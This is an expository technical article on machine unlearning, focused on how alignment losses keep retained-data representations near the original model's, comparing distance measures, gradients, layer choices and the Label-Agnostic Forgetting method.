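# Representation alignment in machine unlearning: holding retained-data features near the original model's

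## Machine unlearning and why changed features break a model

Machine unlearning modifies a trained machine-learning model so that it no longer reflects some of its training data. The term dates to 2015, when Cao and Yang described systems that could quickly and completely forget chosen data and whatever they had derived from it. Many current methods train the network a little further with a special objective. One family applies that objective to the network's internal representations, the vectors it computes between input and answer. These methods change the vectors for the unwanted data and keep the vectors for all other data close to their original values, which is called representation alignment. Alignment is needed because changing the vectors for the unwanted data tends to change the others too, and the network's last layer depends on the vectors it receives from earlier layers.

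### Why data has to come out of a trained model

Privacy law first motivated machine unlearning. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, gives people a right to have an organisation erase their personal data, with exceptions for purposes such as freedom of expression and scientific research. Erasing a record from a model is harder than erasing it from a database, because training spreads the record's influence over the weights.

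The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data from it, or obtaining them through queries, is insignificant. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2024) lists the measures a regulator may impose on a developer that trained on unlawfully processed data, from a fine to erasure of the model. If unlearning worked, it would be a much milder remedy than erasure. Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, reports that the UK's Information Commissioner's Office accepted in October 2026 that removing a person's details from a trained model is still an open problem.

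Copyright is another motive for unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, cite the lawsuits *Tremblay v. OpenAI* and *Kadrey v. Meta* among the pressures on developers of large language models. Developers also want to correct models that learned from mislabelled or poisoned data. Safety researchers want language models to lack detailed knowledge of biological, chemical or cyber weapons. In this case there is no complainant, and often no identifiable list of documents to unlearn.

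### The original, retrained and unlearned models

The training data $D$ consists of a forget set $F$, whose influence must be removed, and a retain set $R$, which is everything else. The original model is trained on all of $D$, and the retrained model is trained from scratch on $R$ alone. The unlearned model is the output of the unlearning procedure.

Researchers widely treat the retrained model as the "gold standard", as *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) puts it, for a simple reason: $F$ cannot have influenced a network that never received it. Training involves chance, however (the starting weights, the order of the examples), so retraining twice gives two somewhat different networks, and a strict definition has to compare probability distributions over networks. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the version of Neel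 and colleagues, which draws on differential privacy, the mathematical theory of how much a single record can affect a result. Write $\theta_u$ for the unlearned model's weights and $\theta_r$ for the retrained model's. The procedure qualifies if, for every set $S$ of possible weights,

$$\Pr[\theta_u \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\theta_r \in S] + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[\theta_r \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\theta_u \in S] + \delta .$$

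When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact. Experiments on deep networks rarely test a condition this strong. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) gives the usual criterion as agreement between the unlearned model's outputs and the retrained model's.

Retraining is a perfect unlearning method, but it takes a lot of computation. As *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) observes, it does not use the original model's weights, and a developer would have to repeat it for every deletion request. Approximate methods start from those weights instead. When $F$ is small, the original model already contains most of what the retrained model would learn from $R$, so a short round of further training should be enough.

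The compute budget is even tighter for current language models, for which *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) calls even a second pass over a small fraction of the retain set prohibitive. This matters for representation alignment because it needs retained inputs. *Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment* (Seo, Kim and Han, 2024) and *Label-Agnostic Forgetting* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which both study image classifiers, limit computation by sampling only as many retained examples as there are forgotten ones.

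### What the retrained model still gets right

Whether a model should misclassify an example it has forgotten depends on what the forget set contains. *Erase at the Core* (2026) distinguishes sample-wise forgetting, which removes individual data points, from class-wise forgetting, which removes every example of one or more classes. Shen and colleagues retrained networks for both tasks, and for a third in which the forget set consists of wrongly labelled examples. The table gives the retrained models' accuracies, in per cent, on handwritten digits (DIGITS) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), each with ten classes.

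| Removed data | DIGITS, forgotten | DIGITS, test | CIFAR-10, forgotten | CIFAR-10, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the samples in classes 5–9 | 98.84 | 99.04 | 78.05 | 87.20 |
| All of class 0 | 0 | 98.81 | 0 | 87.01 |
| Wrongly labelled samples | 0.17 | 98.83 | 7.74 | 64.74 |

In the class-removal row, "forgotten" means test images of the removed class and "test" means test images of the other nine classes. In the last row, forgotten accuracy measures how often the model's predictions match the wrong labels.

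A network that was not trained on a particular handwritten 7 still recognises it, because it was trained on thousands of others. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) therefore sets the target accuracy on forgotten samples to the accuracy on held-out test data. The CIFAR-10 figure in the first row is lower than that, probably because all the removed samples came from five classes, which left the retrained network with fewer examples of those classes, while the test set covers all ten. When a whole class is removed, the retrained network has no examples of it and is never trained to output its label, so its accuracy on that class is 0%.

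Triantafillou and colleagues make the sample-wise case precise using Feldman's memorization score. For a training example $x$ with label $y$, the score is the probability that a model trained with $x$ predicts $y$, minus the probability that a model trained without $x$ does. Typical examples can score near zero. A photograph of a cat labeled "chair" scores high, because no model would predict "chair" without having trained on that example. If every example in the forget set scores near zero, and removing them hardly affects predictions on other examples, the retrained model is nearly identical to the original and almost no unlearning is needed. A method that pushes these examples' representations far away changes the model more than the retraining it is meant to imitate.

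Removing a body of knowledge is harder to define. A developer who wants a model without expertise in bioweapons has some representative texts, not every text that contributed. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore distinguish "untraining", which undoes the effect of the given examples, from "unlearning", which should yield a model like one trained without any example of the behaviour or concept. Nobody has such a model to compare with a large language model, because researchers usually do not control the training data, and the texts in their forget set may never have been part of it. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "unlearning" for deletion of a precisely specified dataset. They classify methods that distort a language model's internal activations as "obfuscation", arguing that the result does not behave like a retrained model. The objection is fair as a matter of definition,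 but a developer worried about weapons may not mind that difference.

### How researchers score the result

The basic scores for classifiers are three accuracies. Retain accuracy is the share of retain-set examples that the unlearned model classifies correctly, forget accuracy is the same share for the forget set, and test accuracy is the share for data outside the training set. In class removal, researchers compute test accuracy separately for retained and removed classes. Forget accuracy should match the retrained model's, so lower is not always better. A good forget accuracy is weak evidence about the representations, since Seo and colleagues reached 0% on a removed class by adjusting only the last layer.

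A membership inference attack uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a given example was in the training set. After successful unlearning, the attack should classify forget-set examples as non-members about as often as it does for the retrained model. For class removal on CIFAR-10, Seo and colleagues report attack success rates of 0.91 against the original model and 0.37 against the retrained one. The attack suits the deletion of particular records, but Triantafillou and colleagues point out that it is a weak test of knowledge removal, because a model can pass on every text in the forget set and still retain knowledge of the rest of the subject.

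Work on language models relies on a few standard benchmarks:

- TOFU consists of questions and answers about fictitious authors, which researchers first teach to a model and then remove in part. Its forget-quality score compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, using the probability each gives to the correct answer relative to incorrect ones.
- MUSE uses news articles and books and has six criteria, including verbatim memorization, knowledge memorization and privacy leakage. Only the privacy criterion, by Yoon and colleagues' account, compares the unlearned model directly with a retrained one; for the two memorization criteria a lower score on the forgotten material simply counts as better.
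- WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It has no retrained reference, and unlearning succeeds on it when accuracy falls, ideally to the 25% that guessing among four options would give.
- MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from school level to professional level. Researchers use it to check that general ability has survived.

### Moved features, fixed head

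A classifier network has a feature extractor and a head. The extractor $\phi$ turns an input $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$, and the head, usually the last linear layer, turns the representation into class scores. Dolgova and colleagues write the network as $f(x) = W^{\top}\phi(x)$, where $W$ holds the head's weights. Training fits the two parts to each other, so $W$ suits the particular representations the extractor produced when training stopped.

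Suppose a network has two features and two classes, A and B. Its head has weights $w = (1, 0)$, so it ignores the second feature and predicts A when the first is positive and B when it is negative. The retained inputs of class A lie at $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$, those of class B lie at $(-2, 1)$ and $(-2, -1)$, and the head classifies all four correctly. The forget set contains one more input of class B, at $(-2, 0)$. Suppose a crude unlearning procedure adds 3 to the first feature through a bias that all inputs share. The forgotten input moves to $(1, 0)$, so the head now predicts A and forget accuracy is zero.

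The retained inputs have moved by the same amount, so class A is now at $(5, \pm 1)$ and class B at $(1, \pm 1)$. The first feature is positive for all four inputs, so the head classifies them all as A and retain accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. The extractor has lost no information about the retained data, and only the head's boundary is in the wrong place. The two classes are as far apart as before, and moving the boundary from 0 to 3 would separate them without error.

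One repair is to refit the head, which takes labelled data. Shen and colleagues designed their method for cases where labels are missing or unreliable, so they leave the head unchanged and move the retained representations back to where the head was trained to classify them. Without this alignment step, class removal left their networks with between 9% and 33% accuracy on the retained classes of four image datasets; with it, accuracy was between 82% and 98%. When they removed scattered samples from CIFAR-10, leaving out the step did not reduce retain accuracy (78.6% without it, 78.0% with it), but on handwritten digits it reduced retain accuracy from 98% to 19%. These large drops are consistent with a misplaced boundary, but accuracy alone cannot prove that cause, since a ruined extractor would produce the same numbers.

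Some feature changes do no harm while the head is fixed. Adding 3 to the second feature instead of the first moves every representation just as far but changes no outputs, because the head gives that feature zero weight. In general, a change $\Delta\phi(x)$ does not affect the outputs whenever $W^{\top}\Delta\phi(x) = 0$. Dolgova and colleagues show that such changes generally do not stay harmless when the head is trained further. In the example, suppose one gradient step on the retained input at $(2, 1)$ adds a tenth of its representation to the head's weights. In the network with unmoved features, the weights become $(1.2, 0.1)$. In the network whose second feature has shifted, that input lies at $(2, 4)$ and the weights become $(1.2, 0.4)$. The class B input that began at $(-2, 1)$ now scores $-2.3$ in the first network and $-0.8$ in the second, although the two networks gave the same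 output for every input before the step.

### The alignment term

Methods that keep retained representations in place have, with many variations, the form

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta; F) + \lambda\, L_{\text{align}}(\theta; R), \qquad L_{\text{align}}(\theta; R) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x \in R} d\big(\phi_\theta(x), \phi_o(x)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights during unlearning, $\phi_o$ is the original model's frozen extractor, and $d$ is a measure of the distance between two representations. The forgetting term $L_{\text{forget}}$ rewards change on the forget set, and the weight $\lambda$ controls how strongly changes to the retained data's representations are penalized. The two terms are not always optimized as a sum. Shen and colleagues alternate between steps on each term because the sizes of the terms differ greatly from one dataset to another.

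The function $d$ compares representations with the original model's, even though success means matching the retrained model, because obtaining the retrained model's representations would require the retraining that the method is meant to avoid. The term is also stricter than a fixed head requires. With an ordinary distance for $d$, it penalises the harmless shift in the second feature as heavily as the damaging shift in the first.

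With squared Euclidean distance as $d$, either shift of 3 in the example adds a penalty of $9\lambda$, so a large enough $\lambda$ favours a change that moves only the forgotten input. Such a change may be hard to find. The forgotten input at $(-2, 0)$ lies midway between the two retained inputs of class B, and any linear map of the features, with or without a shift, that keeps those two fixed also keeps their midpoint fixed. A deep network can change its features nonlinearly, but the closer together the original model placed forgotten and retained inputs, the more sharply the change must vary between them.

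## How to measure whether a representation has moved

An alignment term needs a definition of distance, and the common definitions produce different results even for simple changes. Doubling a vector is a large change in squared distance but doesn't change its direction, so cosine similarity registers no movement. Rotating the vectors of all inputs together is a large change by both measures, but centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares whole sets of representations, stays at its maximum of 1.

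Penalizing the distance between two networks' features is older than unlearning. In 2014 Romero and colleagues trained a thin "student" network to reproduce an intermediate layer of a larger "teacher", a technique now called feature distillation. Researchers in continual learning, who train one network on a series of tasks, needed a similar penalty because learning each new task tends to ruin performance on earlier ones. In 2016 Jung and colleagues froze a network's last layer and penalized the Euclidean distance between its new and old features. This penalty is nearly the same as the alignment term in later unlearning methods, but they computed it on the new task's data because they assumed the old data were no longer available.

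Another approach from continual learning constrains the weights instead of the features. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, and an update $\Delta W$ satisfies $x\,\Delta W = 0$ for every earlier input, then $x(W + \Delta W) = xW$ and the layer's output for those inputs does not change. *KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a relaxed version of this constraint to the retain set in language model unlearning, along with an ordinary distance penalty.

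### Squared distance and cosine similarity

Write $h$ for an input's representation in the unlearned model and $h_o$ for its representation in the original model. The two basic measures are

$$\|h-h_o\|^2=\sum_j (h_j-h_{o,j})^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \cos(h,h_o)=\frac{h^\top h_o}{\|h\|\,\|h_o\|}.$$

Squared distance is zero only when the vectors coincide. Cosine similarity is 1 whenever they point the same way, so a loss based on it usually penalizes $1-\cos(h,h_o)$. With $\theta$ for the angle between the vectors, the two are related by

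$$\|h-h_o\|^2=\big(\|h\|-\|h_o\|\big)^2+2\,\|h\|\,\|h_o\|\,(1-\cos\theta).$$

The first term is the change in length, which cosine leaves out. The second is the change in direction, multiplied by the two lengths.

The vector $h_o=(3,4)$ has length 5. Doubling it gives $(6,8)$, which points in the same direction, so the cosine is 1 and the distance of 5 comes entirely from the difference in length. Rotating $h_o$ by 90 degrees instead gives $(-4,3)$, which has the same length but a cosine of 0 with $h_o$, so the squared distance is $2\cdot 5\cdot 5=50$ and the distance is about 7.07.

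The multiplier in the second term makes squared distance depend on vector length. For vectors of length 5, a given rotation produces a squared distance 50 times as large as $1-\cos\theta$, and for vectors of length 50 it is 5,000 times as large. A weight $\lambda$ that suits one measure or layer may therefore be useless for another.

### Contrastive losses

A contrastive loss makes the similarity between $h$ and $h_o$ count only relative to other similarities. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, trace the idea to a 2006 loss by Hadsell and colleagues, which pulls similar pairs together and pushes dissimilar pairs apart until they are a set margin away from each other. The later triplet loss requires an example to lie closer to a similar one than to a dissimilar one, again by a margin. InfoNCE, now the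 most familiar version, compares one similar pair with many dissimilar ones. Adapted to alignment, its value for input $i$ is

$$L_i=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(h_i,\,h_{o,i})/\tau}}{e^{\cos(h_i,\,h_{o,i})/\tau}+\sum_k e^{\cos(h_i,\,n_k)/\tau}}.$$

The negatives $n_k$ are representations that $h_i$ should not resemble. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive constant, and a small value concentrates the loss on the negatives most similar to $h_i$.

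InfoNCE depends only on differences between cosine similarities, so the lengths of the representations don't affect it. The loss can also be low when $h_i$ has moved a good deal from its original, provided it has moved away from the negatives as well. Suppose there is one negative and $\tau=1$. If $h_i$ has cosine 0.9 with its original and 0.1 with the negative, the loss is 0.37. If the cosines are 0.5 and −0.3, the loss is still 0.37, although $h_i$ is now 60 degrees from its original instead of 26.

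### Centered kernel alignment

CKA is a score for a whole dataset. Let $X$ and $Y$ be matrices whose rows are two networks' representations of the same $n$ inputs, after subtracting each feature's mean over those inputs. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, use the linear form. With $K=XX^\top$ and $M=YY^\top$, it is

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}M_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}^2}}.$$

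Here $K$ and $M$ are $n\times n$ tables, one for each network, of the inner products between the representations of every pair of inputs. CKA treats each table as one long vector and computes the cosine similarity between these two vectors. It never compares an input's new representation with its old one.

CKA does not detect a rotation of all the vectors, a uniform change in their scale, or a constant vector added to all of them. If a matrix $Q$ rotates every row of $X$, then $(XQ)(XQ)^\top = XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top$, so the table of dot products does not change. A common scale factor cancels between the numerator and denominator, and subtracting the means removes any constant vector that all inputs share. If unlearning rotated every input's vector by 90 degrees, as in the change from $(3,4)$ to $(-4,3)$, CKA would still be exactly 1.

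A fixed head is much more sensitive to changes in the features. In the small network of the previous section, the retained inputs have feature vectors $(2,\pm1)$ in class A and $(-2,\pm1)$ in class B, and the head predicts A when the first feature is positive. The table gives the measures and the unchanged head's accuracy after each of five changes to all four vectors.

| Change to every vector | Mean squared distance | Mean cosine | CKA | Accuracy |
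|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double it | 5 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Rotate it by 90 degrees | 10 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Add 3 to the first feature | 9 | 0.32 | 1 | 50% |
| Add 3 to the second feature | 9 | 0.56 | 1 | 100% |
| Multiply the second feature by 10 | 81 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 100% |

CKA is 1 in both rows where half the predictions fail, and it is lowest in a row where none fail. Squared distance does not track accuracy either, but when it is zero, a fixed head's outputs cannot change. A CKA of 1 does not guarantee this, because the inputs' vectors can move while keeping the same arrangement relative to one another.

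This tolerance is useful for comparing networks that started from different random weights. Such networks may learn equivalent features in a different order or orientation, and an input-by-input distance between them would be large despite that equivalence. *Beyond Routing* (2026) gives this as the reason for using representational similarity analysis, a relative of CKA that also ignores rotation and overall scale. For the same reason, Yong and colleagues use CKA to compare unlearned models with retrained ones.

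Even for that purpose, CKA may overstate similarity. Many networks use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. The next layer can undo a reordering of these units, or a scaling of each by its own positive constant, but it cannot undo a general rotation applied before the zeroing. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) therefore defines stricter measures, including a version of CKA, that ignore only the changes a ReLU network can undo. In one layer of small image classifiers, similarity was 0.62 on a strict measure and 0.77 on the corresponding measure that ignores rotations. In another layer, the values were 0.44 and 0.51.

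### The gradient at the starting point

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses the chain rule to write the weight gradient of each of several unlearning losses as the loss's gradient with respect to $h$ multiplied by the derivatives of $h$ with respect to the weights. If the first factor is zero for every input, the weight gradient is also zero, so the loss does not change the weights.

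For cosine similarity that factor is easy to work out. Let $\hat h=h/\|h\|$ and $\hat h_o=h_o/\|h_o\|$ be the vectors scaled to length 1, so that $\cos\theta=\hat h^\top\hat h_o$. Scaling a vector to length 1 has the derivative

$$\frac{\partial \hat h}{\partial h}=\frac{1}{\|h\|}\left(I-\hat h\hat h^\top\right),$$

a step that *Right Makes Might* (2026) spells out for language-model states, and therefore

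$$\nabla_h\cos(h,h_o)=\frac{1}{\|h\|}\left(\hat h_o-\cos\theta\;\hat h\right).$$

The squared length of the vector in brackets is $1-2\cos^2\theta+\cos^2\theta=\sin^2\theta$. The gradient's size is therefore

$$\|\nabla_h\cos(h,h_o)\|=\frac{\sin\theta}{\|h\|}.$$

*On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result for image networks trained without labels.

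Unlearning normally starts from the original model's weights, where $h=h_o$ and $\theta=0$, so the gradient of cosine similarity is zero. The gradient of squared distance, $2(h-h_o)$, is also zero. This is appropriate for an alignment term, since no features have moved yet. The term has no effect until the forgetting term displaces some retained features, and at first it pulls them back only in proportion to the displacement.

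Unlike squared distance, unsquared distance has a gradient of size 1 however small the displacement. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) uses it for retained data. With InfoNCE, the pull towards the original vanishes at $h_i=h_{o,i}$, but the push away from the negatives generally does not, so a contrastive alignment term starts moving retained features before anything else has changed them.

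For a forgetting term, a zero gradient at the start is awkward. The circuit breakers of Zou and colleagues are meant to derail a language model's internal state when it begins to produce harmful text. Their forgetting term is $\max(0,\cos(h,h_o))$, which training tries to lower. In KUDA it is

$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(1-\cos(h,h_o))\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant. The slope of this expression with respect to the cosine is exactly 1 at the start, whatever the value of $\beta$, but the chain rule multiplies it by the cosine's own gradient, which is zero. The retain terms of both methods start at their minimum. In exact arithmetic, then, neither method would ever change a weight.

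This conclusion is derived from the published losses. Zou and colleagues do not mention the problem where they describe their method, nor do Fang and colleagues in their main text. The problem evidently does not stop training, since Zou and colleagues need only 150 steps. Training can proceed because the starting point is unstable. When the angle $\theta$ is near zero, its cosine is about $1-\theta^2/2$, so any small angle produces a gradient that enlarges it. If training adjusted a vector of length 5 directly, with a learning rate of 1, each step would multiply a small angle by about 1.04, and the angle would take about 120 steps to grow from 0.06 degrees to 6 degrees.

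Rounding errors or dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, can probably produce the small initial angle that is needed. Common optimizers such as Adam also help because they divide each weight's gradient by its recent size, which turns tiny gradients into steps of ordinary length. Another loss whose gradient is not zero at the start would produce the angle more predictably.

*Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017) addresses a related difficulty in finding the small change to an input that most alters a classifier's output. The divergence between the old and new outputs is at its minimum when the change is zero, so its first derivative there is zero and gives no direction to search in. The method instead uses power iteration, which starts from a random direction and multiplies it by the matrix of second derivatives to strengthen the directions of greatest curvature. One multiplication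 was enough for good results. In unlearning, gradient descent from a slightly disturbed starting point does much the same thing, but more slowly.

A fixed target avoids the problem because the features begin to move at the first step. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) as pushing forgotten representations towards $c\,u$, where $u$ is a random unit vector drawn once and $c$ is a constant. An adaptive variant makes the target's length proportional to that of the original representation, $h_o$. With squared distance, the gradient at the start is $2(h_o-c\,u)$. For $h_o=(3,4)$ and a target of $(8,6)$, this is $(-10,-4)$, with size 10.8.

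The target has to stay the same. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested a related method on the language model Zephyr-7B. Using the same random vector at every step lowered accuracy on the hazardous-knowledge test WMDP from 54.4% to 26.5%, close to guessing. When the vector changed at every step, successive updates cancelled each other out, so representations stayed close to the original model's and the method failed to unlearn.

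The dot product $h^\top h_o$ also has a usable gradient from the first step, since its gradient with respect to $h$ is $h_o$. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, lower the dot product for forgotten text until it reaches zero. Squared distance from the original is harder to maximize because its gradient is zero at the start, when $h = h_o$, and it has no upper limit. Simko and colleagues report that RepBend, a variant of circuit breakers that uses Euclidean distance for forgetting, is hard to train because its distance terms can decrease without bound.

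### Should a change of length count?

Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, argue for using cosine in both the forget and retain terms of the loss. In their view, direction is what matters in a representation, and a retain term should tolerate the harmless changes in length that fine-tuning causes, so they replaced RMU's squared distances with cosines. Fang and colleagues prefer cosine for forgetting, partly because representations are high-dimensional and sparse, but keep a Euclidean penalty for retained data. Zou and colleagues also use cosine for forgetting and a Euclidean penalty for retained data.

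The effect of a change in length depends on the layers that follow. If a linear head has no constant terms, doubling $h$ doubles every class score, so the top class stays the same but the predicted probabilities become more extreme. With a constant term, the top class can change too. For example, a head that predicts A when the first feature exceeds 4, and B otherwise, puts $(3,4)$ in class B and $(6,8)$ in class A.

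In most language models, a vector's length affects later computation even though the model rescales each vector to a standard length before passing it to the next block of layers. The block's output is added to the vector as it was before rescaling, so the longer the vector, the less each later block changes its direction. For example, $(3,4)$ and $(6,8)$ point the same way, so the block produces the same output for both. If that output is $(-4,3)$, the sums are $(-1,7)$ and $(2,11)$, which point 18 degrees apart. Length stops mattering only after the last block, where the model rescales once more before predicting a word.

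There is also evidence that a representation's length carries information. Draganov and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and measured the lengths of the representations they produced. CIFAR-10 test images had slightly shorter vectors than the training images, and images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes, had much shorter ones. The pattern also held with the two datasets swapped. These networks were trained without labels on a cosine-based loss, so the result may not hold for every classifier. But a cosine alignment term ignores length, so it would not penalize changes to this signal of how familiar an image is. *Beyond Routing* uses Euclidean distance to compare responses to images because cosine would discard differences in length.

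A cosine loss does more than leave length free. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) contrasts it with the dot product, whose gradient can change both length and direction. The cosine's gradient is always perpendicular to $h$. By Pythagoras's theorem, a step of size $\eta$ along it gives

$$\|h'\|^2=\|h\|^2+\eta^2\,\frac{\sin^2\theta}{\|h\|^2},$$

so the vector can only grow. Longer vectors then learn more slowly. Draganov and colleagues prove that when two vectors of equal length both take such a step, the gain in cosine is less than $2\eta\sin^2\theta/\|h\|^2$, so a tenfold increase in length lowers this ceiling a hundredfold. The derivation treats $h$ as free to move by itself, whereas a real network's inputs share weights, but Draganov and colleagues also found the growth in actual training.

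Sondej and Yang found that activations grew during unlearning with a cosine loss, which they consider a flaw. Adding a large perpendicular vector lowers the cosine without removing any of the original vector. For example, adding $(-16,12)$ to $(3,4)$ gives $(-13,16)$. The cosine with the original falls from 1 to 0.24, but the dot product stays at 25 because the component along $(3,4)$ is unchanged. In their comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, the dot-product loss disrupted the model much less for the same amount of unlearning. However, halving a vector also halves its dot product with the original, so the dot product can fall without any change in direction.

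Squared distance is the safer choice for retained data because the later layers were fitted to the old vectors. Cosine similarity ignores changes in length, so it is a reasonable substitute where the network discards length immediately afterwards. Using it elsewhere assumes that the later layers do not use length.

### Which layer and which tokens

In a classifier with a fixed head, the natural place for the alignment term is the layer just before the head. Methods for language models usually align an intermediate layer. The model's output stays exactly the same if every vector at the aligned layer and all the weights after it are unchanged. Zou and colleagues apply their forgetting loss at layers 10 and 20 and train only layers 0 to 20, so the weights after layer 20 stay fixed. On Zephyr-7B, KUDA trains layers 6 to 9 and measures representations at layer 9.

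The best layers to target for forgetting have to be found by experiment. Sondej and Yang compared blocks of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers. After each run, they fine-tuned the model on related facts to test relearning, then measured its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. Accuracy was 37.4% when they targeted layers 6 to 12 and between 41.0% and 48.2% for the other blocks. Fang and colleagues likewise found that middle and deep layers worked badly for forgetting.

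Most methods use the residual stream as the representation, which is the running sum to which each layer of a language model adds its output. Sondej and Yang also changed this, targeting the outputs of the feed-forward part of each layer before the addition, and report a 40% better trade-off between unlearning and disruption. Later layers have longer vectors and would dominate the loss, so Sondej and Yang divide it by the average squared length, a correction that cosine similarity does not need.

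A language model has a separate vector for each token, the word or fragment of a word it processes, so the designer of a method also has to choose whether to compare these vectors one by one or average them first. Averaging can hide changes: if a text has two tokens with vectors $(3,4)$ and $(1,0)$ and unlearning swaps them, the average is $(2,2)$ before and after, though each token's vector has moved by about 4.5. Later layers can draw on every earlier token separately, so preserving their input requires each token's vector to stay close to the original. RMU sums its losses over tokens for both forgotten and retained text.

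One vector can be enough to detect a property of a whole text. Atil and colleagues trained linear probes to recognise toxic text and found that the last token's vector consistently worked better than the average over all tokens. Their forgetting term for toxicity uses only that vector. They take it at nine layers spread through the network because the direction that marks toxicity differs from layer to layer.

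A forgetting loss should be applied carefully to tokens that harmless texts share. Sondej and Yang skip the marker that opens every text. Nothing precedes this marker, so its vector is the same in every text, and changing it for dangerous texts would also change it for harmless ones. Zou and colleagues apply their forgetting loss to both the user's request and the model's reply because this made the result more robust to attack.

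## The contrastive alignment loss of Label-Agnostic Forgetting

At ICLR 2024, Shen and colleagues introduced a contrastive loss that keeps the representations of retained inputs close to the original model's and pushes those of forgotten inputs away from the original model's. The loss is one of the two parts of Label-Agnostic Forgetting (LAF), a label-free unlearning method for image classifiers. It closely resembles InfoNCE, but it never compares a retained input with a forgotten one, and its temperature mainly sets how much weight the forgotten inputs get.

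### Why the old head has to stay

Unlearning methods for classifiers usually need labels to undo what the network learned from the forget set, to restore accuracy on the retain set, or both. Shen and colleagues point out that these labels may be unavailable. Annotation is expensive, many networks are trained on a small labelled set and a large unlabelled one, and a fully labelled dataset may lose its labels before unlearning starts because of privacy rules.

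LAF freezes the head and trains only the extractor because it has no labels for refitting the head. The information the original network learned from labels remains only in its weights, and the head's weights map features to classes. The original network's predictions on retained images could serve as substitute labels, but they come from the same head and would add no new information about the true classes.

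### Two autoencoders and a bounded loss

LAF also uses two variational autoencoders (VAEs) to judge, without labels, when a representation no longer looks like forget-set data. A VAE's encoder compresses an input into probability distributions over a few hidden variables, and its decoder reconstructs the input from values sampled from those distributions. Training reduces the reconstruction error plus a KL divergence penalty, which keeps the distributions close to a standard normal distribution. Because it has few hidden variables, a VAE tends to reconstruct well only inputs that resemble its training data, so its error on a new input roughly measures how much that input differs from the training data.

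The VAEs in LAF work on representations instead of images. They compress vectors of 256 numbers to 8 hidden variables for the simpler datasets or 16 for the harder ones. LAF trains the first VAE, $V$, on the original extractor's representations of the whole training set and the second, $V_F$, on those of the forget set. It then freezes both.

$V$ is meant to describe the retain set, but Shen and colleagues also train it on the forget set. They accept this because it lets a developer train $V$ before any deletion request arrives, and because forgotten data are normally a tiny share of the total. The share is larger in their own experiments, where the three tasks remove about 10%, 20% and 30% of the training data, assuming classes of equal size. The shortcut still did little harm in the sample-removal task, where training $V$ on retained data alone changed test accuracy by less than two percentage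 points on each of four datasets.

Write $q_V(x)=\|\phi_\theta(x)-V(\phi_\theta(x))\|^2$ for the error with which $V$ reconstructs an input's current representation, and $q_F(x)$ for the same error with $V_F$. For a batch $B_R$ of retained inputs and a batch $B_F$ of forgotten ones, the extractor-unlearning loss is

$$L_{\text{UE}}=\sum_{x\in B_R}\frac{q_V(x)}{q_V(x)+1}\;-\;\sum_{x\in B_F}\frac{q_F(x)}{q_F(x)+1}.$$

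Lowering the loss makes retained representations more typical of the original training data and forgotten representations less typical of the original forget set. Shen and colleagues want the network to classify a forgotten image as it would an unfamiliar one, using what it learned from the retained data, rather than at random.

The fractions are there to prevent a collapse, since each stays below 1 while plain squared errors have no upper limit. Each fraction's slope with respect to its error $q$ is $1/(1+q)^2$, so the push weakens from full strength at $q = 0$ to a quarter of that at $q = 1$ and a hundredth at $q = 9$.

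The same slope applies to retained inputs, so this safety also weakens the correction when their representations drift far. If an update shifts a retained representation so much that $V$ reconstructs it with an error of 9, the slope of its term in the first sum is a hundredth of the slope at zero error. The constant 1 in the denominator is in the units of the features, so a network whose feature vectors have larger norms would reach the flat part of the curve sooner.

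LAF leaves out the KL penalties at this stage, although the VAEs' own training includes them. Shen and colleagues dropped them to let the representations move more freely. Restoring the penalties lowered test accuracy in sample removal to between 46% and 59% on three of the four datasets and hardly changed it on the fourth.

The second loss addresses a more basic gap in $L_{\text{UE}}$, which measures whether a retained representation is typical of the training data as a whole, regardless of which input it belongs to. Suppose an update swapped the representations of all handwritten 3s with those of all handwritten 8s. $V$ would reconstruct them as well as before, so the retained sum would not change, but the frozen head would classify every 3 as an 8 and every 8 as a 3.

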